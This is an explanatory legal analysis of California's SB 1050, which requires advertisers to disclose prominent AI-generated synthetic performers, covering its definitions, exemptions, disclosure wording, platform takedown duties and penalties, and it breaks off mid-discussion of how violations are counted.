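# California's SB 1050 and the disclosure of AI-generated performers in advertisements

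## AI-generated performers in advertising, and California law before SB 1050

California's SB 1050 requires anyone who creates an ad and has it published to clearly disclose any synthetic performer with a prominent part in it. A synthetic performer is a realistic human figure or voice that was made with generative AI (systems that produce new images, video, audio or text resembling their training data) and matches no identifiable person. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 16, 2026 at the Los Angeles headquarters of SAG-AFTRA, the US union of screen actors, broadcasters and recording artists. The bill's author, Senator Angelique Ashby, a Democrat from Sacramento, attended. SAG-AFTRA was the bill's sponsor, which in California means the outside group that promotes a bill and often helps to write it. New York's similar law, the first in the country, took effect on June 9, 2026,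 according to the law firm Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026).

Newsom said the law's guardrails would protect both consumers and performers. In the Governor of California's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026), he also said Californians should know "when the person selling them something isn't a person at all". The Legislature wrote only the consumer purpose into the statute. Its findings, reproduced with the final text in GovBuddy's bill-tracking entry *SB 1050* (2026), concern the consumer's interest in knowing about a synthetic performer and the need to prevent deceptive advertising. They do not mention actors or jobs. A day after the signing, Newsom emphasized workers in a post that presented the law as action on the risks of AI, "including by protecting workers". MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom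 Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reported the post alongside the advertising industry's objection that the law puts "severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech".

SB 1050 expressly leaves people free to create and distribute synthetic content, and an advertiser who adds the label may replace every actor in a commercial. Ashby went further than Newsom and was wrong to say the bill was "disallowing AI to replace real people". The bill can help performers only indirectly, if advertisers would rather not print the label or customers think less of a product when they see it. SAG-AFTRA came closer to this when it wrote to the Legislature that disclosure would give advertisers and consumers "a clear choice when it comes to replacing human performers with synthetics".

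The duty to disclose begins on January 1, 2027. SB 1050 sets no starting date, so the default in the state constitution applies. Under that default, bills enacted this session on or before October 2 take effect on the following January 1, according to the California State Assembly's *2026 Legislative Calendar* (2026). The main exception is for urgency bills, and SB 1050 is not one. In contrast, SB 1000, an amendment to the state's AI Transparency Act from the same session, took effect on signing, according to the law firm blog Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026).

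### Synthetic performers and digital replicas

The statute calls the nonexistent person in the ad a "synthetic performer". The lawyers Jablon and Malouf (2026), in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, describe this as a realistic but nonexistent likeness, "not a stylized android". The term excludes a cartoon tiger on a cereal box but covers a realistic woman who holds up the cereal and smiles, if a generative model made her and she doesn't look like any particular real person.

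Some of these figures earn money. The best documented is Lil Miquela, a virtual influencer, meaning a fictional character whose owners sell promotion to brands through its social media accounts. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), an analysis for an April hearing, quotes a *New York Times* article on the character at length. Miquela appeared in 2016 as a Brazilian American teenager from Downey, California, and is now supposedly 22. A team at the technology company Dapper Labs writes the storylines and captions, makes the images and arranges the partnerships. The character has 2.4 million followers, has fronted campaigns for Calvin Klein and Prada, and brings in about $73,920 per post. In 2025 the account posted a picture of Miquela smiling beside Representative Nancy Pelosi at a San Francisco music festival.

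The same article describes Lu of Magalu, the voice of the Brazilian retailer Magalu, who has more than eight million Instagram followers and earns $34,320 per post. Lu has over three times Miquela's audience but earns less than half the fee, so reach alone doesn't explain what brands pay. A smaller account, Mia Zelu, with 167,000 followers, made headlines for "attending" Wimbledon. The dollar figures deserve some caution because they look more exact than such estimates can be, and the committee took them from the newspaper, which cited a report by Kapwing, an online content-creation platform.

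Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", appeared in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls Norwood the most prominent synthetic performer in *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), its analysis for a June hearing. According to the committee, a talent agency signed the character, *The New York Times* profiled it, and it has featured in several advertisements and videos. Its creator called it the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman. SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood "is not an actor" and that its program had been trained on the work of countless professionals "without permission or compensation".

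Norwood and Miquela are slightly odd examples of consumers being fooled, because Norwood is famous for being artificial and much of Miquela's press coverage is about the same thing. Viewers are least likely to recognize an AI-generated performer when it is an anonymous face in a short skincare ad or an anonymous voice reading out a mattress discount, since they have no reason to look it up. A label on those ads could tell them something new. Miquela also predates today's image generators, and SB 1050 covers only figures made at least partly with generative AI, so a Miquela post made entirely with older computer graphics would fall outside the law.

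A digital replica, unlike a synthetic performer, is a computer-made likeness or voice of a particular real person, living or dead. The Assembly committee's example is James Dean, whose digital copy producers cast in a film in 2019, more than sixty years after his death. The same technology may produce both, and the legal difference is whether anyone can recognize the result as a specific person. A recognizable person, or their estate, may have rights to license, withhold or sue over, while a synthetic performer has no such person to ask for permission.

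SB 1050 applies to an ad built around an invented person, but not to one that uses an AI copy of a famous actor with the actor's consent, since the actor is identifiable.

### What California law already covered

Well before generative AI, California gave real people a statutory right of publicity, the right to control the commercial use of their own identity. Section 3344 of the Civil Code makes anyone liable for knowingly using someone else's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness to advertise or sell something without that person's consent. The person whose identity was used can recover damages, the user's profits from it and attorney's fees.

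In September 2024, Newsom signed two more laws at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters, both directly addressing digital replicas. They followed the 2023 Hollywood strikes, in which AI was a central dispute. According to the law firm Proskauer (2024), AB 2602 can make a contract clause unenforceable if it lets a replica replace work the performer would otherwise have done in person. The law applies to new replica performances recorded from January 1, 2025. Enforceability depends on how specifically the clause describes the intended uses and whether a lawyer or union represented the performer. SAG-AFTRA summarizes the law as requiring informed consent, which is roughly its effect, but the law works more narrowly, by making deficient clauses unenforceable. Engadget's *California passes landmark law requiring actors' permission for AI likenesses* reports that it covers commercials as well as film, television,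 video games and audiobooks.

AB 1836 lets the beneficiaries of a deceased celebrity sue anyone who uses a digital replica of that celebrity in an audiovisual work or sound recording without permission. Supporters pointed to an hour-long comedy special in which a media company imitated the late George Carlin without his estate's consent, as ABC News reported in *California governor signs laws to protect actors against unauthorized use of AI*.

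All three laws apply only when a real person is involved. Section 3344 covers people whose likeness an advertiser used without consent, AB 2602 covers performers who signed a contract, and AB 1836 covers dead celebrities with heirs. None of them covers the freckled woman with the cereal, who is not based on a real person. The Senate Judiciary Committee said that existing law addressed the artificial use of a real person's image but did not regulate AI-generated humans who correspond to no one.

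SAG-AFTRA's complaint about Tilly Norwood shows why the union cared about that gap. If a model trained on the recorded work of ten thousand actors produces a face that resembles none of them, each actor may feel that the system used their work, but none is recognizable in the result, as a likeness claim requires. Stronger replica laws don't help here. SB 1111, a companion bill by Ashby that Newsom also signed in 2026, expressly adds digital replicas to the right of publicity but still covers only real people.

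The state's general law on AI content did not ensure that viewers would know a performer was AI-generated, either. The California AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, puts its main duties on the companies that run large generative systems. As the Senate Judiciary Committee described it, those companies must embed hidden, machine-readable markings in the images, video and audio that their systems produce, and must offer users the option of a visible label. An advertiser could decline the label. A viewer might then still identify a synthetic performer with a detection tool, but most people do not use one when watching ads.

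Ashby told the committees that advertisers increasingly use synthetic performers, "often without any disclosure to consumers", and that this lack of transparency deceives consumers and threatens a creative workforce in the hundreds of thousands. Her statement included no count of such ads or estimate of lost work, so the bill went forward on the plausibility of the trend and a few vivid examples. It is much easier to show that California had no rule specifically requiring advertisers to disclose that the person in an ad was made up.

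### The False Advertising Law and the Unfair Competition Law

SB 1050 builds on California's existing general ban on misleading ads, the False Advertising Law (FAL), which begins at section 17500 of the Business and Professions Code. The FAL forbids untrue or misleading statements made to sell goods or services if the advertiser knew or should have known that they were untrue or misleading. A violation is a misdemeanor. Broadcasters and publishers who run a deceptive ad in good faith, without knowing that it is deceptive, are exempt.

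The FAL could already apply to some ads with synthetic performers. If an AI-generated man says a supplement cured his back pain, the ad is misleading because no real person was cured. But an AI-generated model wearing a jacket makes no claim about it, and it is far from obvious that the ad misleads anyone about the product. *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, makes this argument against the bill. California does not require every ad to disclose that the people in it are actors. Labels such as "actor portrayal" correct the false impression that the viewer is watching a real customer describe a real experience, and the foundation would have limited SB 1050 to synthetic performers in ads that could give that impression. The Legislature chose a broader rule, under which failing to label a prominent synthetic performer is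 itself a violation of the FAL, even if nothing else in the ad is misleading.

The Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which begins at section 17200 of the same code, prohibits any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practice. Because it covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can use it to sue over a business practice that violates almost any other law. The UCL also names FAL violations specifically. The state Attorney General, district attorneys, and certain city attorneys and county counsels can sue under it and seek civil penalties. Private plaintiffs can sue only if the practice injured them and cost them money or property, so a shopper who bought the jacket would have to show a loss that came from the missing label. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages, but a court can order the business to stop the practice and give back what it took.

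## What SB 1050 covers

SB 1050 adds one section, 17610, to the Business and Professions Code. An advertiser must make a disclosure only if the message is an "advertisement", contains a "synthetic performer" and features that performer "prominently". Section 17610 defines all three terms in the final text on GovBuddy.

Suppose a skincare company posts a video ad online in which a woman rubs a cream into her cheek and recommends it. The company made her face and body with a video model and her voice with a speech model. She doesn't look or sound like any particular real person.

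### Synthetic performer

Under section 17610, a synthetic performer is a digital "figure, voice, or representation" made wholly or partly with generative AI. It must give a realistic impression of a performance by a human who is not recognizable as any identifiable person.

A synthetic performer can be just a figure or just a voice. The woman in the skin cream ad is both, but her face and body would still be a synthetic performer if the company hired a real actress to record her lines. If a speech model gives a cartoon tiger a natural human voice, the voice can count even though the tiger can't.

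SAG-AFTRA accepted a narrower definition in the commercials contract it negotiated with advertisers, which uses the term only for a figure that is "not voiced by a human performer" (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). That makes sense in a contract about paid work, since a person who voices the figure earns a fee, but a viewer of the skin cream ad sees an invented woman whether or not a human voiced her.

"Representation" is the vaguest of the three words. It may cover body parts, such as a generated hand that turns a watch toward the camera. The technology trade group TechNet (2026) seems to have thought so, because in a June letter to the Assembly it gave a synthetic hand "faithfully modeling the advertised product" as an example of what lawmakers should exempt. Lawmakers did not add that exemption. Hand modeling is also recognized as a kind of performance, since SAG-AFTRA's contract lists hand models among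 its extra performers. A realistic generated hand therefore probably counts.

The next requirement is the use of generative AI. Section 17610 defines this as AI that produces "derived synthetic content" resembling the data it learned from, wording taken almost unchanged from AB 2013, a 2024 California law. The definition plainly covers the models used to make the skin cream ad. It excludes puppets, actors in heavy makeup and anything made entirely with older computer graphics, however lifelike. Two ads that look identical could therefore be treated differently because they were made with different software, which is a little hard to reconcile with a law about what the viewer has an interest in knowing.

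The bill originally covered figures made with AI, machine learning or "computational techniques". TechNet warned that this could include color correction, motion stabilization and image sharpening. Lawmakers narrowed the wording to generative AI in June, which solves that problem. The union's 2025 contract similarly treats conventional computer-generated imagery and visual effects as separate from generative AI.

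Under SB 1050, a figure is synthetic if generative AI was used to make it "in whole or in part", and the statute sets no minimum. If animators built the woman by hand and used an image model only for the texture of her skin, the definition, read literally, would still include her. A court might decline to count such a trivial contribution. The May version of SB 1146, a related bill on health care ads that year, had a qualifier that SB 1050 lacks: it applied to content that AI had "generated or substantially altered", according to the Medical Board of California (2026).

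The doubt doesn't affect most everyday cases, because a label is required only when the performer matches no identifiable person. If the company films a real model and uses a generative tool to erase a blemish, no label is due, because she is still recognizable even though AI made part of the image. If the company swaps her face for an invented one, the label is due because she is no longer recognizable, even though she supplied the body and the movement. The hard cases are therefore mostly invented figures, and it seems reasonable to ask for a label on those.

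#### Realism and human performance

"Realistic" excludes cartoons and obvious robots, but probably not figures with slightly waxy skin or an odd thumb. In a letter, TechNet asked for "highly-realistic", which it said would confine the law to figures "convincingly indistinguishable from natural persons". Lawmakers didn't go that far, though "realistic" is narrower than "human-like", the term in the June version. TechNet's term might not have made the law any clearer, since TechNet says in the same letter that reasonable businesses may reach different judgments about whether content is "highly realistic".

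SB 1050 doesn't assign an agency to decide what is realistic. The advertiser must make that judgment first, and if someone sues, a court decides. The statute also doesn't specify whose impression counts. Its definition of a clear and conspicuous disclosure refers to "a reasonable consumer", but its definition of a synthetic performer has no equivalent. The legislative findings describe uses that "could reasonably be interpreted as a human performance", which suggests that a court should ask how the figure would appear to an ordinary viewer.

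An advertiser who used a well-known AI-generated character such as Tilly Norwood could argue that nobody would reasonably interpret the performance as human. The operative definition gives that argument less support, because it depends on whether the figure creates a realistic impression, and a figure can look real to viewers who know it isn't. Section 17610 has no exception for characters who are widely known to be artificial.

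The figure must also seem to give an "audio, audiovisual, or visual performance". The statute doesn't define "performance", but "visual" indicates that a performer need not speak. The statute doesn't cover a written testimonial from an invented customer, since nobody appears or is heard in it, although the False Advertising Law may well prohibit it for other reasons. The statute also doesn't cover an ad in which a human actor reads a script that a chatbot wrote.

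#### No identifiable person

The last requirement separates synthetic performers from digital replicas by whether the finished figure is recognizable, regardless of its source. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill as introduced excluded any figure "based on" or "derived from" an identifiable person. But under the final text, a company that scans an actress and alters her features beyond recognition has made a synthetic performer.

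Suppose instead that the skincare company pays an unknown actress for permission to scan her, then uses a model to generate a faithful copy of her recommending the cream. She never said the words and may never have tried the cream. Her friends would recognize her, but almost no viewers would. If "recognizable" means recognizable to the ordinary viewer, the figure is synthetic. If recognition by people who know her is enough, it is a replica and SB 1050 requires no label. The phrase "any identifiable natural person" favors the second reading, because it doesn't require fame. Under that reading, an advertiser could avoid the label by licensing an unknown person's face, and viewers still wouldn't be told that the performance was generated.

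A generated face may also resemble a real person by accident. If the resemblance makes that person recognizable, SB 1050 does not apply. The right of publicity in section 3344 may not apply either, because it creates liability only for knowingly using another person's likeness.

The woman in the original skin cream ad raises none of these complications. Generative models made both her digital figure and her voice. She looks and sounds real and gives a human performance, but she does not depict an actual person.

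### Advertisement

SB 1050 defines an advertisement as a message that is intended to induce "the purchase of goods or services", or that could reasonably be expected to do so. The second part of the definition matters for virtual influencers. If a brand pays for a video of an invented woman enjoying its moisturizer, and sales are the predictable result, the video is an advertisement even if the brand calls it entertainment. A video of the same character at a music festival, with nothing for sale, is not an advertisement.

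SB 1050 also leaves out political ads, because voting for a candidate isn't a purchase. An ad in which a generated nurse praises a candidate isn't covered, but one in which the nurse sells the campaign's T-shirts could be. Recruitment videos and public health messages are normally outside the bill too, and appeals for donations most likely are as well.

It is less clear whether SB 1050 covers ads for homes. The False Advertising Law covers the sale of real property as well as goods and services, but SB 1050 refers to "goods or services, as described in Section 17500", and an apartment isn't a "good" in ordinary English. A developer whose video shows a generated family in a new kitchen could therefore argue that the new section doesn't apply to the ad. A prosecutor could answer that the reference to section 17500 brings in everything that section covers. An ad for a real estate agent's services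 wouldn't raise this problem.

The definition covers messages sent "in any manner or by any means", including those on television, streaming services, podcasts, social media and in-store screens. It expressly includes audio, so an AI-generated voice in a radio ad is covered. Huamani (2026) reported in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* that New York's law doesn't apply to audio ads.

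An earlier version of SB 1050 exempted audio-only ads as well. In an August alert to legislators, TechNet (2026) and its allies asked them to restore that exemption, arguing that a spoken disclosure uses up scarce airtime and that concern about synthetic performers is "at its weakest" in audio. The airtime concern is valid, especially for short ads. The second argument is doubtful because a radio listener has only the voice to judge by, while a viewer might also notice a strange hand or a flickering earring.

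### Still images

The skin cream video is an advertisement on any reading of the law. It is much less clear that the law covers a photograph of the same generated woman holding the same jar. This is probably the most important uncertainty in the law's wording, because so much advertising uses still pictures, such as magazine pages, billboards, banner ads and photos of models in online clothing listings.

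The definition of "advertisement" begins with "any audio, video, or audiovisual message" and then lists statements, audiovisual recordings, digital communications and "other representation". It is unclear whether "audio, video, or audiovisual" describes only "message" or everything in the list. If it describes only "message", a photograph on a website is a digital communication or some other representation, and SB 1050 applies. If it describes the whole list, SB 1050 doesn't cover the photograph, because it has neither sound nor motion.

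Some of the wording favors a broader reading of the law. The list includes an "audiovisual recording", and there would be no need to repeat "audiovisual" if the opening words already applied to every item. "Other representation" also sounds like a catch-all. The definition of a synthetic performer mentions a "visual" performance separately from an "audiovisual" one, which might suggest that the law covers photographs, but "visual" could also refer to silent video.

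The bill's history is stronger evidence for the opposite reading. As introduced, the definition began with "any message" and had no limit on the medium. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis shows that in April the author agreed to insert "audiovisual" after "any" and to expressly exclude audio-only ads. Lawmakers later expanded "audiovisual" to "audio, video, or audiovisual" when they brought audio into the bill. Legislators rarely amend a definition without intending to change it, but if the April insertion had limited only "message", it would have had no effect, because the other items in the list would still have covered every kind of ad.

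The May version of SB 1146 covered the "image, audio, or video" of a synthetic performer, so a bill could easily include photographs by using the word "image". SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract describes a still billboard as "non-covered", which suggests that the sponsor was used to thinking of commercials as things that move or make sound. Neither document controls the meaning of SB 1050.

Print ads seem to fall outside the law for a second reason. The duty applies when a person has the ad published in an "advertising medium", which section 17610 describes as one that carries "an audio or audiovisual advertisement" to Californians. A paper magazine carries neither. The definition does name publishers, but the audio or audiovisual requirement at the end of the list seems to apply to them too. A large shopping site or social network is an advertising medium because it carries plenty of video ads.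 Whether the duty covers a product photograph on such a site depends on the meaning of "advertisement".

SB 1050 probably doesn't cover still images. A court could decide otherwise by stressing the law's purpose of protecting consumers, since a generated performer is just as unreal in a photograph. But a violation is also a misdemeanor, and courts traditionally resolve serious doubt about the reach of a criminal law in the defendant's favor. Even so, an ad made only from still images isn't necessarily exempt, because a slideshow of generated photographs set to music is a video.

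### Prominently

A synthetic performer in an ad triggers the duty only if it appears "prominently". The June version of the bill had no such limit. Lawmakers added the word in August, when LegiScan's *CA SB1050* (2026) records two rounds of amendments. They defined it by what the performer does, with no minimum time on screen or size in the frame, and any one of these is enough:

- The performer is in the foreground and demonstrates or illustrates the product or service.
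- It provides or voices the narration or the commercial message, on or off camera.
- It illustrates or reacts to that narration or message.

The woman in the skin cream ad meets the test in several ways. She applies the cream in the foreground and delivers the sales message. If the company removed her image and kept only her generated voice over a shot of the jar, the voice would still be prominent because it provides the narration.

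SB 1050 can cover a generated figure who silently reacts to a narrator, which is all that many people in commercials do. For example, an ad needs a disclosure if a generated woman looks up from her book, touches her cheek and smiles while a human narrator, off camera, promises softer skin in a week. She doesn't speak or demonstrate the product, but she reacts to the narration. The same is true of a generated man who stretches happily in bed while a human narrator describes a mattress.

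The bill's language closely resembles a test the advertising industry has long used to set actors' pay. Under the SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract (2016), a person who is silent but whose face is identifiable is a principal performer if their "foreground performance" demonstrates or illustrates the product, or "illustrates or reacts to" the narration or commercial message. Someone in the foreground "solely as atmosphere" is an extra. The overlap is too close to be a coincidence, especially as the union sponsored the bill, though none of the published analyses gives the source of the wording.

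If the contract is the source, the drafters made one important change. The contract requires a foreground performance in both cases, but SB 1050 mentions the foreground only for a figure who demonstrates or illustrates the product. Read literally, SB 1050 makes a generated crowd at the back of a stadium prominent if it cheers when the announcer names a brand of beer, because the crowd is "reacting to" the commercial message. Those people would not be principals under the contract.

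TechNet objected to this part of the definition in its August alert, arguing that counting any figure who illustrates or reacts to a message is "contrary to an ordinary understanding" of the word "prominently". That is a fair criticism in the case of the cheering crowd, but it is less persuasive for the woman who touches her cheek, since she may be the only person on screen. A judge who wanted to avoid the odd result could rely on the ordinary meaning of "prominently" to require some real visibility, but would have to do so despite a definition that does not mention the foreground.

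The test still excludes many background figures. Generated pedestrians who pass a café window while a real actor talks about coffee neither demonstrate the coffee nor respond to the message, and the same is true of blurred figures who fill a restaurant. In June, TechNet had asked for a wider exemption, covering any synthetic performer used for "illustrative or thematic purposes" who makes no endorsement or material claim. The Legislature instead made illustrating the message one of the triggers for the disclosure duty.

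### The exclusions

One of Section 17610's two exemptions from the disclosure requirement covers ads for expressive works, such as films, television programs, documentaries and video games. It applies only when the ad uses the synthetic performer in a way that is "consistent" with how the work itself does. A trailer for a film with a generated lead can show that lead without a disclosure. A trailer for a film with an all-human cast is not exempt if a generated host tells viewers to buy tickets, because the host does not appear in the film.

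The word "consistent" is open to interpretation. A generated character might appear for ten seconds in a two-hour film but narrate the entire trailer, which is a very different use. The list of works is also open-ended, although it ends with similar "audio or audiovisual works," a description that fits an album or a podcast better than a printed novel.

The exemption depends on what the ad is selling. A soft drink commercial isn't exempt just because it runs before a film or inside a video game, and a skin cream ad isn't exempt just because the company shot it like a short drama. The film or game itself usually needs no exemption because it isn't an advertisement.

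The other exclusion is for ads in which the use of generative AI "solely involves" translating a human performer or providing other accessibility features. If a real actress recommends the cream in English and a speech model dubs her into Spanish, the company doesn't have to label the Spanish version. The June text covered only translation. TechNet asked lawmakers to add accessibility features, such as audio descriptions, sign language overlays and improved captions, and the final text uses almost the same wording TechNet proposed.

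Without that addition, a generated sign language interpreter in the corner of the screen might have counted as a synthetic performer delivering the commercial message. The word "solely" keeps the exclusion narrow. If the Spanish version also includes a generated friend who admires the actress's skin, AI has done more than translate, and the friend needs a disclosure. The exclusion doesn't cover translating the original generated woman's words, because she isn't a human performer.

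SB 1050 has no exclusion for small businesses, obvious fiction, synthetic doctors or ads that make no factual claim about the product. The Assembly privacy committee explained that the June version would have left ads with invented health care providers to SB 1146 if both bills became law. The signed text, however, contains no such provision.

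## What SB 1050 requires and how it is enforced

### Who must make the disclosure

Section 17610 makes it unlawful to "create and cause to be published" an ad with a prominent synthetic performer unless the ad has a clear and conspicuous disclosure. Read literally, the word "and" limits the duty to someone who both creates the ad and causes it to be published.

If the skincare company's own staff generate the woman, edit the video and upload it to a social network, the company has both created the ad and caused its publication. But many companies hire an agency to make an ad and then buy the airtime themselves. On the literal reading, neither the agency nor the company then has to disclose anything, because the agency only created the ad and the company only caused its publication.

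Some of the drafting supports that reading. Section 17500, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code*, applies to people who "make or disseminate or cause to be made or disseminated" a misleading statement, so any one of those acts is enough. A health care ad provision in the June version of SB 1050 also referred to an entity that "creates or causes the creation of" an ad. The drafters therefore had wording that would cover a company that commissions an ad, but they did not use it in the main duty.

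A court would probably reject the literal reading, because it would exempt most advertisers large enough to hire an agency. The court could more easily treat a company that orders an ad, approves the script and pays for the result as having created it through the agency. An agency that makes the ad and places it with broadcasters has done both things on any reading. It is less clear whether the law covers an agency that delivers a finished file and has no part in placing it.

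An influencer who uses AI to generate a woman praising the cream, then posts the video for a fee, has also done both. If the influencer only reposts a video that the company made, the duty most likely stays with the company. The company has a better defense if it paid for the influencer's post but never saw it, because it is hard to argue that the company created that video.

Lawyers are advising advertisers to address this in their contracts. Jablon and Malouf recommend adding warranties and indemnities on synthetic content to vendor and influencer agreements, and ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* suggests terms that allocate responsibility for compliance. An indemnity can require the agency to repay the company, but it doesn't prevent a prosecutor from suing the company.

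### What the disclosure must look like

A disclosure is clear and conspicuous if it is "difficult to miss" and "easily understandable", and if a reasonable consumer "would notice, read, and comprehend" it. The medium, format and context all affect whether a disclosure meets this standard. The signed law doesn't set a type size, screen position or duration for the disclosure.

According to the final text on GovBuddy, the disclosure must be "substantially similar" to either "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted." The first suits almost any ad. The second is shorter, at 30 characters rather than 47, but it would be false in an ad that shows a human performer alongside a synthetic one.

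Other wordings may satisfy the law. "This person is AI-generated" probably does, and it may be clearer to viewers who don't know the term "synthetic performer". "Made with AI" is riskier because viewers could think it refers to the background or the script.

In the skin cream video, the company could put the first model wording in white letters on a dark band below the woman's face, starting when she first appears and staying up long enough to read comfortably. That should meet the standard, but the same words in pale gray during the final second would not. A spoken disclosure alone is a poor choice for social media, where many people watch with the sound off.

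The disclosure in a radio ad obviously has to be spoken, although "read" makes no sense for audio and "depicted" hardly fits a voice. The first model wording takes about three seconds to say, which is a tenth of a 30-second ad and a fifth of a 15-second one. TechNet's complaint about scarce airtime is therefore strongest for the shortest ads. The statute doesn't prevent the AI-generated voice from reading the disclosure.

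SB 1146, the related bill on health care ads, was more specific about the form of the disclosure. A fact sheet from the office of Senator Lena Gonzalez, the bill's author, describes on-screen text in a prominent place and an easily readable size. In audio, the disclosure would have had to come at the beginning, clearly spoken and easy to hear. An Assembly committee held the bill on August 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026), so those rules are not law. An advertiser who followed them would still have a good argument that it complied with SB 1050.

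Suppose the company also cuts a six-second vertical video for a social network. The safest place for the disclosure is on the video itself, where "No human performer is depicted" fits on two short lines. A caption is riskier because many apps hide all but the first line or two. Hashtags such as "#ad #skincare #AI" are easy to miss and don't mention the performer. The platform's own AI label may not mention the performer either, if it shows only that someone used AI somewhere in the post.

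TechNet had asked for a rule requiring only that disclosures be "readily accessible", which might have allowed a link to an explanation. A notice that viewers must click to find would probably not be "difficult to miss".

The advertiser has to make these choices without official guidance or any right to fix a mistake before a lawsuit. TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2026) warned of suits over "judgment calls" about whether a disclosure was good enough. That worry is reasonable for the small social post, but much less so for an ad with no disclosure.

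### What broadcasters, platforms and publishers must do

A television station or social network that merely carries the skin cream ad has no duty under section 17610 at first. It doesn't have to screen ads, ask advertisers how they made them or add labels. It doesn't have to act on a viewer's complaint, or even on a letter from a prosecutor. Its duty arises in stages:

1. A court issues an order. The order must either find that the ad violates the chapter or forbid the creator to publish it. It need not be a final judgment, because the statute includes injunctions under section 527 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which covers temporary and preliminary orders.
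2. Someone serves the order on the advertising medium, with enough information to identify the ad. A copy of the video and its web address should be enough.
3. The medium removes the ad, disables access to it or stops distributing it in California. It must do so "as soon as commercially reasonable and technically feasible", with no fixed deadline.
4. The medium stops accepting payment for further distribution of the ad. The statute doesn't require it to refund what the advertiser has already paid.

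The medium can keep showing the ad in Nevada. If it ignores the order in California, the medium itself violates section 17610 and faces the same remedies as an advertiser.

The first-stage order may concern more than a missing label, because "this chapter" refers to the chapter containing the whole False Advertising Law. A court might find that an ad gave a false price for the cream, even though its synthetic performer was properly labeled. Once served with that order, the medium would have to take down that ad too.

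The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in April that the original bill could have made a broadcaster liable for a third party's unlabeled ad, and that the bill's author had agreed to make liability depend on a court order. This change protects media more than the FAL's existing exception, which requires good faith and ignorance of the deception. Under section 17610, a platform that knows an ad lacks its label can keep running it until someone serves an order.

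Under SB 1050, a company that can't remove an ad or stop its distribution is not an advertising medium. The Assembly privacy committee said this would protect service providers that act only as conduits. A local station that produces a commercial for a furniture store and then airs it may be both a creator and a medium. If so, it can't wait for a court order before adding the label.

The takedown rule will probably matter little for short campaigns, because a two-week campaign will often end before a prosecutor can notice the ad, file a case and obtain an order.

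### What public prosecutors can seek

A violation of section 17610 "constitutes a violation of Section 17500", a misdemeanor punishable by up to six months in county jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both. A prosecutor could bring criminal charges over a missing label, but a civil case is far more likely because the penalties can be larger and the burden of proof is lower.

Under the UCL, public prosecutors can seek an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17204*, the city attorneys and county counsels who can sue are mainly those of cities with more than 750,000 people and counties that contain such a city.

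The FAL has its own civil penalty, which neither the Assembly privacy committee nor the Senate Judiciary Committee mentioned when describing the bill's remedies. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*, anyone who violates "any provision of this chapter" is liable for up to $2,500 per violation. The Legislature put section 17610 in the same chapter, so the FAL penalty appears to apply along with the UCL one, for a maximum of $5,000 per violation.

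SB 1050 mentions enforcement only under the UCL, but it doesn't exclude other routes. It says a violation "may be enforced" under the UCL, and another clause preserves existing remedies under section 17500. Courts have also applied penalties under both laws to the same false ads. In *People v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2017), the online retailer appealed to the California Court of Appeal over $6,828,000 in civil penalties from a case brought under both.

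Section 17536 also lets more officials sue, since it allows "any" district attorney, county counsel or city attorney to bring a case, whatever the size of the population they serve. The city attorney of a town of 60,000 could therefore sue over the skin cream ad. Prosecutors have some financial reason to sue, because the statute reserves the penalty money for enforcing consumer protection laws.

A court can also order the company to stop running the ad without a label. If the company intentionally disobeys the order, it owes up to $6,000 for each violation under *Business and Professions Code section 17535.5* (Public.Law), and each day it continues to disobey counts as a separate violation.

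### What the advertiser must have known

Suppose the skincare company believes the woman in the agency's video is a real actress. Section 17610 doesn't make the duty to disclose depend on what the company knows. ArentFox Schiff, commenting on the bill over the summer, called this "a less forgiving standard" than New York's, which requires actual knowledge. But section 17500 covers only statements that the advertiser knew, or with reasonable care should have known, to be untrue or misleading. It is unclear whether that condition also applies to section 17610.

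On one reading, SB 1050 doesn't require proof of knowledge. Section 17610 defines a complete violation, which under the statute counts as a violation of section 17500 with nothing more to prove. The lawmakers were also aware of New York's knowledge condition and didn't copy it. The FAL's civil penalty fits this reading well because it applies to a violation of any provision in the chapter, including section 17610.

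The other reading is that a violation of section 17500 has to meet that section's own terms, including its standard of care. This reading is more attractive in a criminal case, since courts are reluctant to convict people who were not at fault. A court could apply the stricter rule to civil penalties and still require negligence for the misdemeanor, although the statute doesn't make that distinction.

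The choice matters less than it seems, because negligence under section 17500 is fairly easy to show. In *People v. Forest E. Olson, Inc.* (1982), a California Court of Appeal case, a real estate company had advertised 926 addresses as homes it sold within four or eight days. Its computer department supplied the list, and the vice president in charge of marketing never checked it. The list included 286 new homes that seemed to sell instantly because the company wrote up each listing agreement only when it found a buyer.

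The trial judge thought it reasonable to rely on the printout. The appeals court reversed, holding that "blind reliance" on others does not satisfy the duty of care and that section 17500 includes a duty to investigate. One phone call to the employee who supervised sales of the new homes would have settled the matter. The court also attributed the combined knowledge of different employees to the company.

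Under that reasoning, the skincare company would have little excuse if its own design team generated the woman and the marketing department didn't ask whether she was real. It would have a stronger defense if an outside agency supplied a signed release from a supposed actress and nothing looked suspicious. In that case the company may have taken reasonable care, so the outcome would depend on which reading the court adopts.

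An advertiser is in a weaker position if it knows that the performer is synthetic but wrongly believes its label is conspicuous enough. It knew all the relevant facts, and the law has no safe harbor for that mistake, even an honest one.

### How courts count violations

The $2,500 maximum applies to each violation, but neither penalty statute defines how many violations one ad produces. Suppose the skincare company runs its unlabeled video in 40 placements, each on a different website or streaming channel. Half a million people watch it, and 2,000 of them buy the cream. The maximum penalty depends almost entirely on the method of counting:

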